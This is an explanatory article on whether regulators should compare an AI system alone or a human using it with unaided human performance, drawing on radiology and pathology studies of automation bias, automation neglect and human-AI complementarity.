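# AI alone or human with AI: which should be compared with human performance before approval

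## Three candidates for comparison: the human, the AI and the two together

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes on work that trained people do, such as reading X-rays, assessing defendants for bail or helping to fly an aircraft, someone has to decide whether it performs well enough, often by comparing it with human performance. Many of these systems never act on their own, so the approver also has to choose whether to compare the AI alone or the human and AI together.

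A device might read chest X-rays as accurately as specialist radiologists in a test on stored images. In the hospital, a radiologist will look at the same X-ray, decide whether to follow the device's output, and sign the report. The patient therefore receives the radiologist's decision, which the test did not measure. Radiologists and devices usually work this way in the United States, where the tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm used in that study had performed comparably to board-certified radiologists. An approver could test the device alone or the radiologist using it, and the two tests can lead to opposite verdicts.

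### Where the human benchmark came from

"At least as good as a human" became prominent as a criterion in the debate about automated vehicles. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport ministry set up in 2016 under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, drew up twenty rules. The second allows a state to license an automated system only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". This is slightly stricter than parity because it requires an improvement. It does not require perfection, since the third rule allows for accidents that the technology cannot avoid, provided the overall balance is positive.

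The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5 of the scale of driving automation. At Level 4 the driver can hand over the whole task on certain roads and in certain conditions, and at Level 5 the vehicle drives itself everywhere. Nobody is expected to correct such a system while it is driving, so other road users encounter the performance of the system alone. The sixteenth rule calls for a clear distinction between driverless systems and those in which a driver keeps responsibility and can overrule the machine.

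A person can overrule much of the AI used in medicine and the courts, yet people apply the same benchmark to it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Agarwal and colleagues quote this remark and separate two questions that Hinton treated as one: whether an AI predicts better than humans, and whether hospitals should then use it to automate decisions or to assist the people who make them. A good result for the AI alone answers only the first question.

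### Three performers, four comparisons

The *unaided human* does the task without the AI but with any other tools and information the study allows. A radiologist, for example, may have the patient's history and laboratory results, which the AI may not have received. The *AI alone* is scored on its output, which no person can change; regulators call this standalone performance. The *assisted human* sees the AI's output and makes the final decision.

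Researchers often call the assisted human a team. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the word for the human who is responsible for the prediction after consulting the AI, although "team" can suggest two equal partners. This person's distinctive power is to *override* the AI, that is, to make a decision that departs from its output, rightly or wrongly.

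These three can be compared in four ways. Comparing the AI with the unaided human tests for *parity*, meaning that the AI performs at least as well as the chosen human comparator. Comparing the team with the unaided human tests for *augmentation*, meaning that the AI improves the person's work. Comparing the team with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything to the system's output. Comparing the team with the better of its two members tests for *complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, meaning that the team outperforms both.

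The ranking of the human, the AI and the two together can change with the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, describes a series of experiments in which the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, the humans alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When they classified images of birds, the humans alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%.

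| Comparison | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| AI against unaided human | AI ahead by 18 points | AI behind by 8 points |
| Team against unaided human | Team ahead by 14 points | Team ahead by 9 points |
| Team against AI alone | Team behind by 4 points | Team ahead by 17 points |
| Team against the better of the two | Team behind by 4 points | Team ahead by 9 points |

An approver who tested for parity would accept the hotel-review system and reject the bird classifier. Yet people using the bird classifier did better than either the people or the classifier alone, while people using the hotel-review system did worse than the system alone. A test for augmentation would accept both. The complementarity test compares the team with the AI when the AI is stronger and with the human when the human is stronger, so it is always equivalent to one of the other two team comparisons.

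Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the easier test, augmentation, is sensible where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Where automation is possible, they argue, most people assume that the combination should outperform both the human and the AI alone, since otherwise they would use the better of the two. Human-AI teams often fail to outperform both.

Complementarity also doesn't guarantee that a team is worth using. Ferrario and colleagues observe that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. A team can also achieve it by a negligible margin while requiring a lot of time and training, or achieve it on average while doing worse for some groups of patients.

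"The better of the two" has a second possible meaning. The standard definition takes whichever component is better over the whole set of cases. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, prefers to take the better component in each case. Suppose a human is right in 85% of cases and an AI in 90%, and their errors are independent. The better component overall scores 90%, but at least one of the two is right in 98.5% of cases, because both are wrong in only 1.5% (15% of 10%). Ferrario proves that a team that picks one of the two answers in each case can at best equal this stricter benchmark. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a team therefore cannot achieve complementarity in the stricter sense and could achieve it only under the standard definition.

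### What counts as better

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the simplest score, but it can mislead when a condition is rare. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a reader who declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Medical studies therefore usually report two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, so a reader who flags 87 of 100 cancers has a sensitivity of 87%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears, so a reader who clears 900 of 1,000 healthy people has a specificity of 90%.

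Many AI systems score each case, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It measures how well a reader or system ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.90 means that the system scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 90% of the time.

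A team can gain sensitivity and lose specificity at the same time, and whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. In the decision model of Agarwal and colleagues, a reader should flag a case when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the reader should flag any case with odds above 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Two approvers with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether the team beats the human if they weigh the two errors differently.

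### Too much weight and too little

A human assisted by an AI can make errors that neither would make alone. *Automation bias*, which means giving the AI's output too much weight, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor cancels a safe prescription because the software raised a false alert. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared.

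*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software's alerts were correct and rose by 86.6% when the software was wrong. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group working without alerts. This is the troubling case for an approval, because the assisted human does worse than the unaided one.

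*Automation neglect*, the opposite fault, is giving the AI's output too little weight relative to one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of pneumonia at 10%, see that the AI estimates 70%, and move only to 15% when the two pieces of evidence together would justify 40%. This counts as neglect even though the radiologist paid attention to the AI and moved in the right direction.

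### How a team's accuracy is made up

A short formula connects these faults to the four comparisons. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of the AI's correct cases that the team also gets right, and *s* the share of the AI's wrong cases that the team gets right. Then:

**team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s**

Out of 1,000 cases, an unaided human with 85% accuracy gets 850 right, and an AI with 90% accuracy (*a*) gets 900 right. If the team is right in 95% of the cases the AI gets right (*r*) and 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong (*s*), it gets 855 + 30 = 885 right, or 88.5%.

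The AI alone scores 90% and the team scores 88.5%, so both pass the comparison with the human, who scores 85%. But the team does worse than the AI alone, so it fails the test of complementarity. The person rejected 45 correct AI outputs, which lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and corrected 30 wrong ones, which raised it by 3.

The comparison with the AI always comes down to this balance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide decisions into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. The AI's accuracy is the share of correct outputs that the person followed plus the share that the person wrongly overrode. The team's accuracy is the same share of correctly followed outputs plus the share of wrong outputs that the person overrode. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

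**team accuracy − AI accuracy = (1 − a)·s − a·(1 − r)**

In the example, a person who still overrode 5% of the AI's correct outputs would have to correct more than 45% of its errors for the two together to outperform the AI alone. That threshold changes as the AI improves.

How often people follow the AI is a poor guide to the team's accuracy, which depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and a person follows it seven times. The team scores 100% if the person's three overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but 40% if they all fall on correct outputs.

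Measured values can be less favourable than those in the worked example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of cases. They varied how much of the model's reasoning people saw. With the least reasoning shown, *r* was 67.8% and *s* was 43.8%, which gives a team accuracy of 61.8%. With the most, *r* rose to 77.4%, *s* was 35.4%, and team accuracy was 66.9%. Across all the displays, participants wrongly overrode the model in 20.8% of decisions and corrected it in 9.7%.

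The fuller display thus raised accuracy mainly because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the display helped people spot the model's mistakes. The participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers, so the figures may not apply to experts. Because every group received advice, the experiment can show that the teams performed worse than the AI, but not whether the advice helped people at all.

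Even when all three accuracies are known, *r* and *s* do not by themselves show how much the AI influenced anyone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agreed with the AI's. In the worked example, the unaided human could be 85% accurate both on the cases the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Assistance would then have cut accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong from 85% to 30%, which is severe automation bias. But those cases could also be hard for people, so that the unaided human gets only 40% of them right, and 90% of the others. Assistance would then have lowered accuracy on the hard cases much less, from 40% to 30%. The team's accuracy is 88.5% in both scenarios. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how people judge the same cases with and without the AI's output.

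## Chest X-rays: radiologists given an AI more accurate than most of them

Agarwal and colleagues collected professional radiologists' judgements of the same chest X-ray cases with and without AI, as part of a larger experiment with 227 participants. They circulated the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. The AI was more accurate than most of the participants. They took some account of it but, on average, did no better with it than without it.

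### The experiment

The cases came from the records of 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several findings. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the structures around it).

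The radiologists saw each case in one of four forms: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This design separates the effect of the AI from that of the history, which consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, an opacity can be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. CheXpert had no access to the history, so the radiologists could in principle add something to its predictions.

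For each finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they saw published figures on the AI's accuracy and fifty example X-rays with its predictions, and they had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

Most participants (159) read X-rays from 60 patients, once each. Another 33 read X-rays from 60 patients in all four forms, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups' readings show how a radiologist's judgement of the same patient changes with the AI.

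Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital, each with at least ten years of experience. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave it exceeded 50%.

### Closer to the AI but no closer to the specialists

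On this standard, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that optimally combined each radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's reached 0.88. The radiologists' judgements therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, and a person who used both perfectly would have outperformed the AI.

The AI's ranking depends on whose opinion is treated as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues used the consensus of the other participants instead of the five specialists' opinions, the AI fell to between the 43rd and 48th percentile, slightly below the typical radiologist.

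Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from its predictions by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the predictions reduced this gap by 18.3% but did not bring the radiologists closer to the specialists' standard. Their distance from that standard was 22.6 points when they had only the X-ray. A radiologist who gives a 20% probability to a finding that is absent counts as 20 points away. Clinical history reduced the distance by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points. AI assistance increased it by 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error makes an improvement of more than about half a point unlikely. The radiologists were also about 4% slower with the AI.

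Seeing the AI's predictions helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others, and on average the gains and losses roughly cancelled. When the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, radiologists' assessments moved closer to the standard. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, their assessments moved further away and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but hurt those who, without it, were confident that a finding was absent.

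Using other standards changed this result only slightly. The AI's estimated effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points, when the researchers used the specialists' average probability without converting it to yes or no, to a decline of 1.9 points, when they used the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

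### How an informative prediction can mislead

A person who handled probabilities correctly could not, on average, do worse after seeing an additional prediction, because they would ignore it whenever it added nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes that would explain the losses. Their model of how people revise a probability uses odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. New evidence should multiply the odds by the number of times more common it is when the finding is present than when it is absent. If an AI output is nine times as common among patients with the finding as among those without it, it should turn odds of 1 to 3 into odds of 9 to 3, a probability of 75%.

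Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each piece of evidence a weight:

**log odds with the AI = *b* × (log of the AI's factor) + *d* × (log odds without the AI)**

Someone who uses the evidence correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, provided the factor covers only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists showed automation neglect, with estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own judgement.

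Suppose that a radiologist gives full weight to their own estimate of 25% but a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence. A factor of 9 then counts as about 1.8, and the probability rises to 37% instead of 75%. The participants' follow-up decisions implied that a false alarm was typically about half as bad as a miss, so they should recommend follow-up whenever the probability exceeds about one third. At 37%, this radiologist correctly recommends it. If the AI's factor had been only 3, the correct probability would have been 50%, which also calls for follow-up, but the radiologist would have reached only 31% and made the same decision as without the AI, to recommend nothing.

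Neglect of this kind provably cannot make a decision worse if *d* equals 1, though the estimate of 0.88 is only close to that. The radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if they cross the threshold, they would also have crossed it had they used the evidence correctly. Giving the AI too much weight, however, can lead a radiologist to cross a threshold that they should not have crossed.

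The losses must then have another source. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to the radiologist and the AI looking at the same image. If both respond to the same faint shadow, the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists revised their probabilities as though the prediction were an independent second opinion, a mistake the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*.

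Treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of all patients have a finding, and that a radiologist and the AI each put one patient's probability at 30%. The AI's prediction on its own is evidence for the finding, because it is double the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent revises upwards, to about 35% even at a weight of 0.26, and recommends follow-up. But the same shadow on the X-ray raised both estimates. If only 25% of patients with this pair of readings have the finding, the radiologist should have revised downwards. Without the AI, they would correctly have recommended no follow-up.

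The data fit this account much better than they fit neglect alone. For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although correct revision would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what the mistake should do to them:

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the standard |
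|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by each group's share, the three changes left the radiologists about 0.2 points further from the standard, which is practically zero. Correct use of the AI would have brought them closer to it in all three groups.

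The evidence that radiologists weighted the AI and their own judgement unequally is weaker than the evidence that they treated the AI as independent. People's stated probabilities often differ from how often they turn out to be right. When the researchers corrected for this, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement, which removed most of the imbalance. The model in which radiologists treated the AI as independent still fitted far better than its rivals. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, but not this modelling.

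### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If AI assistance helps on some cases and harms on others, a hospital could decide case by case who should read the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for doing this. It uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or an assisted one. It balances the harm from wrong decisions against the cost of a reading, which is $10 for a radiologist and nothing for the AI.

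For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should involve a radiologist grows, levelling off at 51%. In most of these cases, the radiologist should work without the AI. Radiologists assisted by the AI get few cases because the AI alone outperforms them when its prediction is near zero, and unaided radiologists outperform them when its prediction is uncertain. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the policy that minimises wrong decisions also saves $4.90 per case.

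If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the policy would leave only 21% of cases to the AI alone, even if a miss cost $10,000, and would give most of the rest to assisted radiologists. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes they make now, which training might reduce. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have nevertheless argued for clearly separate roles, in an editorial that the Radiological Society of North America publicised (RSNA, 2025).

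No hospital used this policy in the experiment. The researchers calculated its results from readings by people who had not been told that the AI was handling the easy cases, and knowing this might change how they read. The calculation also treats one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. An AI that safely rules out airspace opacity saves radiologists no time if one of them must still examine the image for a fracture.

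### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. An approver might want to limit the device to similar radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues tried to identify such radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), which reanalysed the readings of 140 participants across 15 findings.

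Without AI, each radiologist's average error was between about 6 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. The effect of AI assistance ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal overall, the range was much wider, from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict these differences, either separately or together. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from assistance either. They can appear to if the same unaided readings are used to measure both skill and benefit, because a radiologist who has bad luck on one set of readings will probably do better on the next, with or without an AI. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the benefit of assistance on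 another, the apparent advantage for weaker readers was no longer statistically significant.

The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. Radiologists did worse when the AI's errors were larger, both over all findings together and on half of the individual findings. These were CheXpert's own errors on real cases, unlike the wrong advice that researchers have planted in mammogram experiments. People's knowledge of their own ability may also matter. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy. Hospitals do not routinely measure how realistic these beliefs are, so it would be difficult to make this a condition of approval.

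### A check on prostate scans

Agarwal and colleagues tested one algorithm from 2019 on stored cases and judged the answers against expert opinion. The participants had only brief training with the AI, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A newer algorithm might give fewer of the uncertain predictions that lowered radiologists' accuracy, and radiologists might learn when to trust the AI after months of daily use.

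In a smaller experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Biopsies had established the right answer for every test case, which is a firmer standard than the previous experiment used. In the first round the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with any suspicious area outlined, and then gave a final diagnosis. They were right 63.2% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI was right 69.3% of the time. The corresponding AUCs were 0.674, 0.701 and 0.730.

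Here assistance did improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but they always made the assisted diagnosis second, so some of the gain could be due to a second look. With assistance they were still less accurate than the AI in this round, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap was clearer in a second round, at least a month later, when they saw the AI's answer from the start and knew how accurate they and the AI had been in the first round. On 100 cases, the AI scored 76.0% and the assisted radiologists 69.6%.

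The radiologists lagged behind the AI because more of their overrides were wrong than right. In the first round, each radiologist disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 cases and switched to its answer on fewer than 5 of them. Of the remaining 18 or so overrides, about 8 were right and 10 wrong, a net loss of 2 cases. In the second round, they overrode the AI on about 22 of the 100 cases and were right in 35.3% of those, a net loss of about 6. Telling them that the AI had been more accurate did not make their overrides more selective.

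Chen and colleagues did find one team that outperformed the AI in the first round. When all eight assisted radiologists decided by majority vote, they were right on 73.3% of the cases, against the AI's 69.3%. In the second round, however, they scored 75.0% and the AI 76.0%. Few hospitals could also assign eight radiologists to each scan.

### The verdict under each comparison

An approver who compared CheXpert alone with unaided radiologists would probably have approved it, since it agreed with the five specialists more closely than most of the radiologists did. If the standard had been the participants' own consensus, CheXpert would have scored slightly below the typical radiologist. The prostate AI would have passed the same comparison with biopsy results as the standard.

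Comparing assisted with unaided radiologists gives the opposite result for CheXpert. Radiologists using it were no more accurate on average and slightly slower, so an approver would have had no reason to approve it as an aid. The prostate AI would still have passed, by three percentage points in the first round.

Neither device would have evidence that one radiologist using it reliably outperforms the AI alone. CheXpert did better than assisted radiologists where it put the probability of a finding near zero, but human judgement was more valuable where the AI was uncertain. An approver could therefore license CheXpert to clear only the X-rays for which it predicts a very low probability of a finding, and have unaided radiologists read the others. The approver would then need to test the whole arrangement, including the rule that divides the cases, because neither the AI's AUC nor the assisted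 radiologists' average would measure its performance.

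## Mammograms and tissue slides: what wrong AI suggestions do to expert readers

CheXpert helped radiologists in some cases and misled them in others, and its average effect combined the two. Several research groups have studied the harmful cases separately, often by making up wrong suggestions and telling readers they came from an AI. Readers followed many of these suggestions, sometimes even when they had long experience. Whether readers would do better without the AI depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

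### Planted errors on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on next steps. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

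| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the last two columns can't all be attributed to wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not test radiologists without the AI. The two columns therefore compare different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

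Part of the gap probably also reflects help from the correct suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for five months on average and the very experienced ones for almost eleven years, yet the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. The inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for them to defer to the AI.

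The suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%) and wrong for 12. Weighting the figures in the table by these numbers gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group matched the supposed AI's accuracy. But the researchers had set that accuracy, so this ranking would not apply to a real product.

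A more recent experiment in Milan also used deliberately wrong recommendations. Radiologists followed them in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* in July 2026.

### The same readers without the AI

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI, a comparison that the mammogram experiment lacked. In the other three, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" for each X-ray. The researchers again chose the words themselves, labelling four cancers normal, eight healthy patients abnormal, and the other 78 correctly.

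The researchers also told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the output was "Abnormal". The table gives the errors on the 12 wrongly labelled X-rays.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
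| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong output clearly increased errors, but the evidence on how to present it is weaker. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had doubted the cover story. Each read four cancers per session, making 20 readings, so one reading changes the share of missed cancers by five percentage points. Deleting the result significantly reduced only the unnecessary scans, and adding the box significantly reduced only the missed cancers. The session with the box always came last, after the radiologists had already read each X-ray three times.

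*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial product and its real mistakes. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product had missed and 14 of its false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% with the AI. On the false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

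Wrong "Abnormal" labels had made Bernstein's radiologists worse, but false alarms coincided with an improvement in this study. The form of the output may explain the difference. The commercial product marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and attached the score to the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The low score could have reassured them even though the study counted the mark as a false alarm.

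Experts can also be good at rejecting wrong output. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested an AI on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them, including 52 where the AI had missed something. This count excludes any errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it cannot show how often the AI misled them.

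### Tissue slides and a model weaker than the pathologists

Two earlier experiments in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue, used errors that working models actually made. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is a common treatment for one type but often unsuitable for the other. Each pathologist diagnosed every slide twice, once with the model and once without, at least two weeks apart. They used the model first for half of the slides.

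The unaided pathologists were right 89.8% of the time, the model 84.2% and the assisted pathologists 91.4%. An approver who compared the model alone with the unaided pathologists would have rejected it. The 1.6-point gain from assistance could have been due to chance. Nine of the 11 pathologists, analyzed as a group, did improve significantly, but that analysis leaves out the other two, whose combined accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1%.

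The small average gain combined large effects in opposite directions. A correct prediction multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 4.3, and a wrong one cut them to about a quarter. For a pathologist who would have been right 90% of the time without the model, a correct prediction would raise that figure to about 97%, and a wrong one would lower it to about 69%. Both effects held at every level of experience.

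Even the model's own score depended on the pathologists, who chose which parts of a slide to upload. The same slide could therefore produce different predictions for different users. Anyone testing such a model alone would still have to decide who selects its input.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with a model's estimate. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells to work reliably, and the researchers used one such threshold, 25%, to classify estimates as right or wrong.

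In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, a net loss of nine correct classifications. Yet assistance brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages overall, reducing the average error from about 14 points to about 12. An approver would have to decide which result matters more for patients.

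Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 out of 560). The 560 include all the occasions when the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice must have overturned correct judgements at a higher rate. On the other hand, some experts with estimates near 25% might have crossed the threshold on a second look even without the AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how many.

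### Why readers follow wrong output

A person who sees a number before making an estimate tends to be drawn towards it, an effect that psychologists call *anchoring*. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in the same tumour-cell data by treating each assisted estimate as a weighted average:

**assisted estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate**

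The AI's weight was about 0.44, so an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, above the 25% threshold. If the first estimate was right, the laboratory might run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that giving an adviser's estimate about half the weight can be sensible when the adviser is independent and well intentioned. Better evidence of a fault is that the experts also moved towards inaccurate predictions, although less strongly. Even this movement may overstate the AI's influence, because a second estimate tends to correct some of the error in the first, and so can move towards the AI's prediction even if the expert hasn't seen it.

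The experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. They had only ten seconds for half of the images, and the AI's weight was 0.48 for these, compared with 0.41 without the limit. In each condition, 19 correct judgements were overturned. The overturned judgements were on average 28 points from the true percentage with the limit and 19 points without it, but these groups are too small to show that time pressure made the errors worse. The AI also seemed to help under pressure, since the time limit increased the average error by 1.7 points without the AI and by 0.5 points with it.

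Another possible cause is that readers stop searching too soon when the AI marks nothing. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it on cancers the AI had missed. This is consistent with a less thorough search, but the change is small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

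Concentrating on marked areas can also be useful. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a study in which AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The box in the chest X-ray experiment may have helped similarly. It appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal, yet radiologists missed fewer of the cancers labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on some images, leaving more attention for the others.

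Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63.3% of readings without it and 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% in both conditions, but each group had only 30 such readings. The most experienced pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment also relied less on the AI. But the screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the AI's misses still greatly reduced their sensitivity.

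In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch supports making people accountable for their decisions, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. But in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists made more unnecessary referrals when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. A permanent record of contradicting the AI could expose a radiologist to blame, so agreeing with it may feel safer.

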